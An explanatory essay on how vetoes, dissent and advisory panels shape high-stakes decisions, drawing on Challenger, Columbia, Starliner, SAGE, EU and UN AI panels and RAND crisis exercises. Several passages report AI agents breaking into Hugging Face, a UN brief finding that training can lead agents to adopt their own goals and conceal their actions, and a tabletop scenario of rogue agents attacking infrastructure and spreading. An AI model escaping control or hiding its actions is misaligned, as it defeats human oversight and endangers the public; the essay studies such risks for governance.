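Now suppose the danger lies in one reviewer's field, and the system looks safe to the other four. The specialist still objects with a probability of 0.8, but each of the others objects with a probability of only 0.1. A single veto fails only if nobody objects, which happens 13% of the time (0.2 × 0.9^4), so it stops 87% of these systems. Majority rule requires three objections. At least two of the other four object 5.2% of the time, and the specialist joins them in 80% of those cases. Three of the others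 almost never object without the specialist, so majority rule stops only about 4% of these systems.

| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous systems stopped, if all five can see the danger | Dangerous systems stopped, if only one can | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 87% | 41% |
| Two | 99.3% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Three | 94% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Five | 33% | 0.008% | 0.001% |

"Unanimity" can mean that all members must agree to release a system (the top row) or that all must agree to stop it (the bottom row), so a committee should specify which it means.

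Suppose 50 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous. If everyone can see the danger, letting one objection stop a system catches about three more dangerous systems per 1,000 than majority rule, but it also stops 381 more safe ones. The one-objection rule is better only if missing a dangerous system is more than 132 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If only one specialist can see each danger, the rule catches about 41 more dangerous systems and still stops 381 more safe ones, so it is better if missing a dangerous system is more than about nine times as bad as stopping a safe one.

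A committee that knew which specialist would matter could give only that person a veto, which would stop 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Usually it doesn't know, and giving each of five fields a veto brings the share of safe systems stopped back to 41%. The committee could ask for a specific reason with every objection. If this cut each reviewer's false alarms from 10% to 2%, the five vetoes together would stop under 10% of safe systems. But the committee might start asking for proof instead of reasons, which would silence real objections too.

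Real reviewers are also not independent, because they read the same test report and listen to one another. If all five always drew the same conclusion from the report, they would amount to one reviewer, and every rule would stop 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Suppose they do this half the time and otherwise judge independently. When everyone can see the danger, a single veto then stops 90% of dangerous systems and 25% of safe ones, while a majority stops 87% and 5%. The veto loses half its advantage in catching dangerous systems, and the majority stops more safe systems than it would if the reviewers were fully independent. Adding a sixth reviewer who reads the same report would help little under either rule.

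### The night before Challenger

Spaceflight has the longest record of formal objections to dangerous decisions. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had got past a seal. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

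At first, Thiokol effectively had a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, according to testimony in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Thiokol's representatives then asked to talk privately, and did so for about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

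The veto belonged to Thiokol as a company, so its managers could withdraw it while the engineers still objected. The commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". Lund gave a different reason, though both could be true. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff felt they had to prove the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. NASA's managers had a reasonable point, since gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify his concern. But he had been trying to get the relevant data since October, and his inability to give a number was a sign of how little anyone knew about flying in such cold.

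The objection also never reached the people with the final say. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, told the commission that they hadn't known of it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, telephoned the programme head late that evening to warn that rough seas might delay recovery of the spent boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he regarded the matter as settled at his own level. In 1985 Mulloy had put a formal constraint on launches over the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row without the officials above him knowing. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people making the decision would have launched if they had known all the facts. The officials said much the same, but their answer is weak evidence because it would have been hard to say anything else after seven deaths.

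A veto therefore depends on its holder's willingness to use it and keep to it. In the example where only one specialist can see the danger, suppose pressure cuts the chance that the specialist objects from 80% to 20%. A single veto then stops 48% of dangerous systems, down from 87%, and most of the remaining stops come from colleagues who object for unrelated reasons.

### Columbia and the right to be heard

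In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images. Managers did not pursue them, partly because they could not find an official requirement for the images. The engineers therefore had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the images that might have proved it. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, drafted an email protesting the decision but did not send it to management. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts.

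A rule for counting votes at a launch meeting would not have helped, because the engineers were asking for information and had nothing to vote on. A right to object is more useful if it includes a right to demand a quick, inexpensive test.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such an arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. NASA gave senior engineers and safety officials authority separate from that of programme managers, and adopted a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or take the dispute to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the administrator, who heads the agency. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons.

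The launch of STS-121 in July 2006 tested the new system. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both voted "no-go" because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue, and that a long delay would increase schedule pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their dissent but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the station. The shuttle landed safely.

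A single-veto rule would have kept STS-121 on the ground. The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a flight with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster would still end safely 49 times out of 50. But his process was far better than the one used for Challenger in 1986, because the person with authority heard the objections from the people who held them, explained why he disagreed, and was publicly responsible for the decision.

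### Starliner

In June 2024 several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station, and NASA had to decide whether they should return in it. Officials dismissed early rumours of formal dissents by saying that there was no consensus yet to dissent from. On 24 August NASA chose to bring the capsule back empty, and the astronauts waited for a SpaceX craft. *Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) reports that officials called the decision unanimous. Steve Stich, the programme manager, denied that there had been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

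NASA's investigation report of February 2026, whose section on organisation draws on 66 interviews, gives a very different picture. One participant recalled, "There was yelling in meetings." The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that investigators found overly optimistic presentations by some managers at NASA and Boeing had discouraged dissent, and that one interviewee compared holding an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. Lund described the same reversal 38 years earlier, before two reforms. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that people berated safety engineers with microphones muted.

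Yet the dissenters' side prevailed, and an earlier review was more favourable. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which draws partly on direct observation of NASA's decision-making, commended the agency's handling of the mission, according to Tribou (2025) in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. Jared Isaacman, who presented the 2026 report as administrator, was also criticising decisions made under his predecessor. But the interviews contain too many similar complaints to dismiss as politics, and a group can reach a sound decision through a bad process, especially when the crew has another way home.

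The capsule landed safely, but a thruster on the crew module failed during the descent. That left only one working thruster for that axis of control, and the investigators wrote that its loss "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been aboard. The safe landing therefore does not show that the stop was a mistake. The stop also had tolerable consequences. It kept the two astronauts in space until the following March and took two colleagues off the next flight, but it put nobody in greater danger than the alternative.

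Objections had less effect before the launch. Thrusters had already failed on two uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without fixing the underlying heat problem. According to Aerospace America, investigators found that the wish to have two companies able to carry crews sometimes overrode technical concerns. Doubts are easier to act on after a programme has visibly gone wrong than when everyone is waiting for it to begin.

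NASA also made dissent harder by not declaring a mishap (its term for a serious accident) or a close call while the capsule was in orbit. Engineers who want to object need to know whose decision it is, and the safety panel found that the lack of a declaration left staff confused about who had authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel recommended making such declarations mandatory for anything affecting crew safety.

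### "Who can say no?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) applies this history to AI companies. It defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to do so when they should have. Warning, auditing and recommending a halt don't count as control. By this definition, most of the advisers described earlier have no control.

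Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name an owner for every consequential decision, someone with defined authority who can later explain it. These decisions include choices made before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A signature alone achieves little. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, signed the company's final recommendation, and when the director of the Marshall centre saw the signed recommendation the next morning, he took it as a reason not to pass the concern on. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the record to show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it.

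The challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the answer. A later objection can show that the company listened, but it can't have affected the decision. Anyone who overrides a warning must answer it in writing, and the override is recorded under their name. The challengers' names stay confidential so that junior staff can object without being punished.

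Rosenbacke and colleagues would give most objectors at an AI company the right to a written answer, much as Scolese and O'Connor had, but not a veto. Each objector would therefore have less power than in the launch poll they cite, where one "no-go" holds the rocket. They would give a separate authority to stop work to a supervisor inside the company who is outside the chief executive's control and paid from a pool funded by all participating companies. The supervisor could halt only actions on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability, starting a very large training run, or letting agents operate outside an isolated environment.

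The European Commission has legal means to restrict a model, and the US Commerce Department took two models offline in June. The paper therefore understates what governments can do when it suggests that, for most AI companies, an outsider can today ask, warn or publish but not stop anything. But neither body has a supervisor inside an AI company who can halt a risky internal test before it starts. METR's staff, who have access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, are closer to the work but have no announced power to stop it.

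For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds each power, how often anyone has used it, and how long building and checking take. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may mean either careful supervision or careless earlier work. They leave the authority to stop a system to a later contract among companies, and eventually to law.

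The evidence for the proposal is mainly historical. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms for saying no, from Roman tribunes to the cord with which any Toyota worker can stop the production line. Its authors concede that these examples were chosen to illustrate recurring principles and don't establish that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

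### Objections to vetoes

A reviewer who can be publicly blamed for approving a system that causes a disaster, but not for blocking a useful one, has a reason to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. In the five-reviewer example, if fear of blame doubles each reviewer's false alarms from 10% to 20%, a single-veto rule stops 67% of safe systems instead of 41%. Majority rule stops about 6%, so it is much less sensitive to timid reviewers.

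Their remedy is to judge the process rather than the outcome, so that a person who weighed the evidence properly has a defence if things go badly. This should help, but only if someone examines refusals as carefully as approvals. The paper proposes that an outside body review the supervisor's decisions not to act, and that companies have a fast right of appeal against a stop. A company will appeal against a costly stop, but the people who would have used the system probably won't.

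Another objection is that a veto fails when it matters most. Thiokol's veto lasted less than three hours, and the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman lasted five days at most. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company that would lose years of work if stopped could leave the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They also cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A weak veto may be worse than none, because other reviewers can become less careful when they expect it to hold.

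This is an argument for allowing overrides openly. If managers can get past an objection only by making the objector withdraw it, they will press for that, as they did at Thiokol, and the record will then show agreement. If a named superior can overrule it in writing, as Griffin did, the objector doesn't have to pretend to agree, and more senior people can see that there is a dispute. But a determined chief executive can still go ahead, so the power to override should belong to someone who doesn't gain from the launch. At OpenAI, that would mean the Safety and Security Committee rather than management.

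Vetoes may also go to people who lose nothing by using them. In their abstract, Rosenbacke and colleagues require the person in control to have something to lose by not stopping a dangerous system, but not by stopping a safe one. When officials took Fable 5 offline, hospitals and security teams had to do without it, but the officials did not. A rival company's expert might even profit from a stop. But people who approve a release often don't bear its risks either, so the same objection applies to them. It is a good reason to keep competitors from holding vetoes and to include someone who can speak for the users.

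All three objections are much weaker if one objection leads to a short pause instead of a permanent stop. In the earlier example, withdrawing a system counts as a loss of 10 units and pausing it for a test counts as a loss of 1. The test catches 80% of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If each objection leads to withdrawal, the average loss from a single veto is 4.1 units per safe system reviewed. If it leads to a pause, and to withdrawal only when the test also shows danger, the average loss falls to about 0.8. When only one specialist can see the danger, majority rule stops 4% of dangerous systems, while the pause rule stops 70%, provided the test's errors are unrelated to the reviewers'.

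The pause gains nothing if the committee only waits and then votes. The four other members will have learned nothing new, so they will outvote the specialist as they would have before the pause. They need to run the test, or at least see the specialist's evidence and answer it. The pause also needs an end date and someone outside the launch team who can extend it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

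The disruption an objection causes also depends on its scope. On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol first said that NASA should wait until noon or later the next day. By evening its engineers were recommending a minimum temperature of 53°F, and Mulloy complained that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might ground the shuttle until April. NASA could have accepted the limit for one morning and argued about the general rule afterwards. A safety committee can likewise hold back one model, or one of its functions, for a few days without first agreeing on a standard for every later release.

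## How should an advisory panel report disagreement to those who decide?

An objection can change a decision only if the person deciding hears of it. Many outside experts who advise governments on AI sit on panels that can't block decisions, so their influence depends on how they present their views. When panel members disagree, they can negotiate one agreed statement, or they can set out the competing views and say what would have to be true for each to be right.

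Suppose that, of the five experts whose estimates of serious harm ran from 1% to 40%, the lowest three expect a filter to hold and the other two expect criminals to get past it. All five could probably sign a statement that the risk is low but warrants close monitoring, but that wouldn't show the company that it should test the filter. In barely more words, they could report that the risk is 5% or less if the filter holds and 20% or more if it doesn't, and that a two-day test would show which.

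### The case for each

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, argued for the second kind of advice in *Nature* in 2010. He called it plural and conditional because it offers several defensible answers and states the assumptions and values behind each. In his view, a single answer requires a known list of outcomes with credible probabilities, which experts often lack. They may not know the probabilities, may disagree about which outcomes matter, or may not know what could happen.

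A panel that agrees on one recommendation despite its members' disagreement has to settle questions that aren't scientific, such as how much harm to some people is acceptable for the benefit of others. This leaves the choice to scientists nobody elected, and a minister can then present the recommendation as science and deny having made the choice.

The main argument for an agreed statement is that a minister with ten minutes can act on it. Negotiating a text also forces experts to answer one another, whereas a list of opinions leaves the decision-maker, who is the least qualified to judge, to choose between them. A leader who has already decided can also more easily pick a convenient expert from a report that lists separate opinions. In the example, a chief executive who wants to launch could quote "5% or less" and leave out the rest of the sentence.

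Experts may also lose some credibility when they disagree openly. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on science communication and found that telling people that experts disagree tended to have negative effects, while giving a range around an estimate generally did not. But those experiments tested members of the public, and a minister who works with advisers every week may react differently. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes how each member voted on interest rates, and investors still take its decisions seriously. However, that committee produces a decision along with the dissents and answers much the same question at every meeting.

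### SAGE in the pandemic

The UK relied on agreed statements throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. Its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met more than a hundred times from January 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, co-chaired it. SAGE drew on a subgroup of modellers, SPI-M-O, for forecasts of the epidemic. Several university teams ran separate models on the same question, compared results and agreed a consensus statement, usually with a range. SAGE discussed this alongside other evidence, and officials wrote short minutes of its conclusions. The minutes sometimes gave a level of confidence but didn't attribute opinions to individuals.

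Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had looked at SAGE's minutes only once or twice and had relied on Whitty and Vallance. A disagreement among modellers therefore reached him only if it appeared in three successive summaries: the modellers' statement, SAGE's minutes and the spoken briefing.

Around 10 March 2020 Steven Riley, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, argued in a paper for his fellow modellers that the government's gradual approach would overwhelm intensive care and that much stricter measures should start at once. His argument does not appear in the minutes of SAGE's meeting on 13 March, which record that SAGE was "unanimous" that measures to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Only the next sentence, about countries such as China, made clear that the peak would come once a country relaxed its measures. A minister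 who missed this condition would have seen a unanimous scientific reason not to try suppression. Noticing it might have led them to ask how long Britain could keep such measures going and what it could do with the time.

The two chairmen also differed. In private notes obtained by the Inquiry, Vallance described Whitty as more inclined to delay. Whitty, who was worried about the harm restrictions would do, told the Inquiry the differences between them were small. Even a small difference over how to weigh deaths from a virus against the damage from a lockdown is partly about values, so on Stirling's argument, Johnson should have been the one to settle it.

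Johnson received agreed statements but still looked for other opinions. On 20 September 2020 he and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, held a video call with scientists including Sunetra Gupta, Carl Heneghan and Anders Tegnell, all sceptical of lockdowns, and John Edmunds, a SAGE participant who wanted tighter restrictions. The next day SAGE put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown on its list of measures to consider immediately. Johnson did not order one, and England went into a four-week lockdown on 5 November. It was reasonable to let scientists who disagreed argue in front of him, but the balance of speakers on the call could not show him how epidemiologists in general were divided. SAGE could have told him that by reporting the competing views itself.

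Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. She found that SAGE had provided high-quality advice extremely quickly, and summed up the governments' response as "too little, too late". The UK locked down on 23 March 2020. Modelling in the report suggests that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000, though nobody can test such an estimate.

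The advisers were criticised too. The Inquiry found no basis in behavioural science for "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. Scientists on SAGE's behavioural subgroup had already denied recommending it, but it still influenced the timing of restrictions. Carefully agreeing a panel's text therefore gives little protection against a claim that enters the discussion another way. In October 2021, two House of Commons committees had made a broader criticism, blaming the slow start partly on groupthink among scientists and officials.

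Hallett also wanted a broader range of experts. Her recommendations include a register of experts with open recruitment, places at SAGE for representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and prompt publication of technical advice and minutes. SAGE could give ministers detailed projections of infections, but no comparable group did the same for lost schooling or jobs, so ministers had to guess at much of that side of the choice.

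The Inquiry found that the government had not given SAGE clear objectives. If scientists don't know whether ministers want to minimise deaths or keep hospitals from overflowing, they have to assume an aim, and their advice then contains a political choice. Ministers made this worse by insisting that they were "following the science". Whitty told the Inquiry that the phrase had become "a millstone round our necks".

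In its first response, Keir Starmer's government pointed to improvements since the pandemic and promised to consider the recommendations carefully. Open recruitment and faster publication would let more people see and challenge SAGE's advice, but they would not require SAGE to record who disagreed with a conclusion and why.

### The EU panel and its majority of 31

The European Union's scientific panel on AI can act formally on a majority vote. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert". It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. An alert must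 name a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the company.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets panel members start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. Issuing it takes a simple majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so 31 must agree when all 60 seats are filled, and not answering an email has the same effect as voting no. The panel can change this through its rules of procedure, which must cover voting "including through silence procedure", where silence normally counts as consent. In an emergency, how the panel counts silence could determine whether an alert goes out in two days or two weeks.

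*Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (European Commission, 2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to launch measures or close the case. The Office can ask for more information before it decides, and any restriction on the model would come later. This timetable suits a model whose abilities look worrying, but is too slow for a jailbreak that is already spreading online.

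The panel also has limited access to evidence. To get information from a company, the member leading a task (the rapporteur) needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members), and the AI Office can still refuse. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally three people in total, may see what the company sends. If they find something alarming, an alert needs the votes of at least 28 colleagues who have not seen the evidence. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it also creates a hidden profile, in which most members must either trust three colleagues or vote on what is already public.

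When the AI Office receives an alert, it learns that a majority of the panel is worried. The alert doesn't have to include the vote count or the minority's reasons, so the Office might not learn whether the panel split 31 to 29 or agreed unanimously. The Office may learn even less when a proposed alert fails. If 25 members think a model is dangerous and 35 don't, no alert goes out, just as none would if nobody were concerned. The panel could solve both problems by attaching the vote and a minority statement to each alert, and by sending the Office a note whenever a sizeable minority wants one.

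The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert, though the panel might issue one confidentially. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, about models escaping control, monitoring their reasoning, and AI that improves itself. The panel was less than two months old at the time of the announcement, so this first case is weak evidence of how fast it could act.

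### The UN panel and its "broad consensus"

The United Nations panel has 40 members, who first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Their mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". A minister can learn from the disclaimer that some members may disagree, but not whether they dispute a detail about farming or the warning that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes.

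In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue that the panel smoothed over the disagreements it was supposed to document. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and present competing views with the basis for each. They also object that the panel relies heavily on evidence from AI developers, even though it warns in the same report that developers assess their own systems.

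An agreed definition can also hide a dispute. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that the panel's consensus definition of AI systems, as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", leaves out the people who design and train them. The panel did not overlook human responsibility, since, as Salvaggio acknowledges, it attributes harm primarily to design and deployment decisions in the same report. But a government that copied only the definition into law would leave out that attribution.

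Governments gave the UN's scientific panel on AI little guidance on disagreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed notes of dissenting opinions, and two-thirds votes when members could not reach consensus. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead.

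Tucker and colleagues' larger complaint is about independence. The UN's member states appointed the panel, and its funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The report gives no funding amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that the panel has been captured. Dignum has her own connection to the panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, as the article discloses.

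The *FAQ* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that members must disclose conflicts of interest, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the findings need no UN approval. This gives the panel more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But a disclosure that only officials can read does not help a minister judge an adviser. The EU already publishes the declarations of each of its panel members, so there is no obvious practical obstacle to publishing them.

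The panel was quicker after the Hugging Face incident. It published a brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's announcement and less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR published their technical findings. That is fast for a panel of 40 people from every region of the world. The panel saved time by publishing an unedited version and by drawing on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and existing research. But by then OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run and released Astra, so the brief came too late for either decision.

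*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. These problems call for different remedies. A company can isolate its test systems within weeks, but fixing the second problem might require it to rethink how it trains its models.

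This comes close to plural advice, but the release doesn't show how members divided over the two lessons, if they did. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, also doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, so a minister can't learn from it how likely the cheaper remedy is to be enough. The panel may not prescribe policy, but it could still state which findings would show that better isolation had failed.

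### Dissent in the footnotes

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to support the *International AI Safety Report*, which started with the clearest written rule for dissent. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the procedure for the first report, the chair tries to reach consensus among the nominees and decides if they can't agree. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice updated in July 2025 for the second report, again allows dissenting views to be noted. Both documents also call for the report to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree.

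In the second report, the nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". A government's nominee can therefore object to a sentence but can't block it, so the report isn't limited to what every country accepts. The dispute rule covers nominees, not the more than 30 people who wrote the text. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor. Decision-makers can learn how the group interprets the evidence, but not which members would endorse a particular claim.

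Comparing the three panels is of limited help because they share members. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU one. Two of the report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, and at least three of its other contributors sit on the EU panel. These appointments are sensible because few people know the field well, but the same warning from all three bodies would not be three independent opinions.

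Dissent in a footnote also often fails to reach the people who decide. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and followed the correct procedure for recording its dissent. In an annex, it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The following July, a White House official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the footnotes of the 90-page document.

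A panel that wants decision-makers to notice a dissent should put it on the first page, next to the conclusion it disputes, in the dissenters' own words. The panel can still report what its members agree on. The five experts in the example disagree about the filter, but they could all sign a statement that the decision depends on it.

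## What do crisis exercises with officials show?

A minister who sees on the first page that experts disagree may still have to act within the hour. The closest evidence on how officials would do this in an AI emergency comes from exercises that simulate one. Hurley explains in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that in a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a crisis to a group and talks them through how they would respond.

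The US government held its first crisis exercise on AI in June 2024, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office practising their response to a security incident in an AI system. RAND runs a much larger series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task, though definitions vary. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 exercises in nine scenarios over about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page gives a total in the hundreds.

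### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND used the "Day After" format for exercises on nuclear proliferation before adapting it to information warfare, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AI version, 10 to 16 people typically play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. The players need no preparation, and the game takes two hours.

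A subject expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and answers questions. A facilitator, playing the national security adviser, then leads a discussion of aims, options drawn up by fictional staff, and what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the group decides again. Notetakers record the discussion, and after several games RAND's analysts compare the notes to find which judgements the recommendations depended on, and which abilities and plans participants wished they had.

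*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four groups that played a crisis game over two months starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

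In the first turn, all four groups discussed who was responsible for the attack, because their recommendations depended on the answer. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A president can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess in the first hours could prevent the right response.

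Participants therefore also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

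Participants had trouble turning these steps into orders. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, but they didn't know which were most at risk or whether the government was able to shut them down. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors but wanted far more detail. The government would also have depended on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. Many participants noted that most people with the skills to analyse it worked for private companies.

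Participants still disagreed about how to respond once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. In two groups, some thought the government might ask civilians to destroy robots that could be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck machines needed for the recovery. Ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

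### Claims that officials could not check

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six games. In the scenario, US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have already built AGI and asks for government support. Participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

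Participants who believed in such an advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. The recommendations also depended on how much time people thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Two advisers who seem to disagree about how bold to be may actually disagree about how much time is left, and a chair can check this by asking each of them for a date.

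*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis exercise run ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and it causes a pandemic. The participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI merely adds to existing biological dangers or transforms them, and whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people likely to misuse them.

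RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* synthesizes 26 games across five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, so its overall conclusions cannot be credited to Cyber Surprise alone.

### Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held one exercise in each of three countries, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The European officials faced an awkward choice about a company that, in the scenario, their own government had backed. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the results in July 2026 as *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

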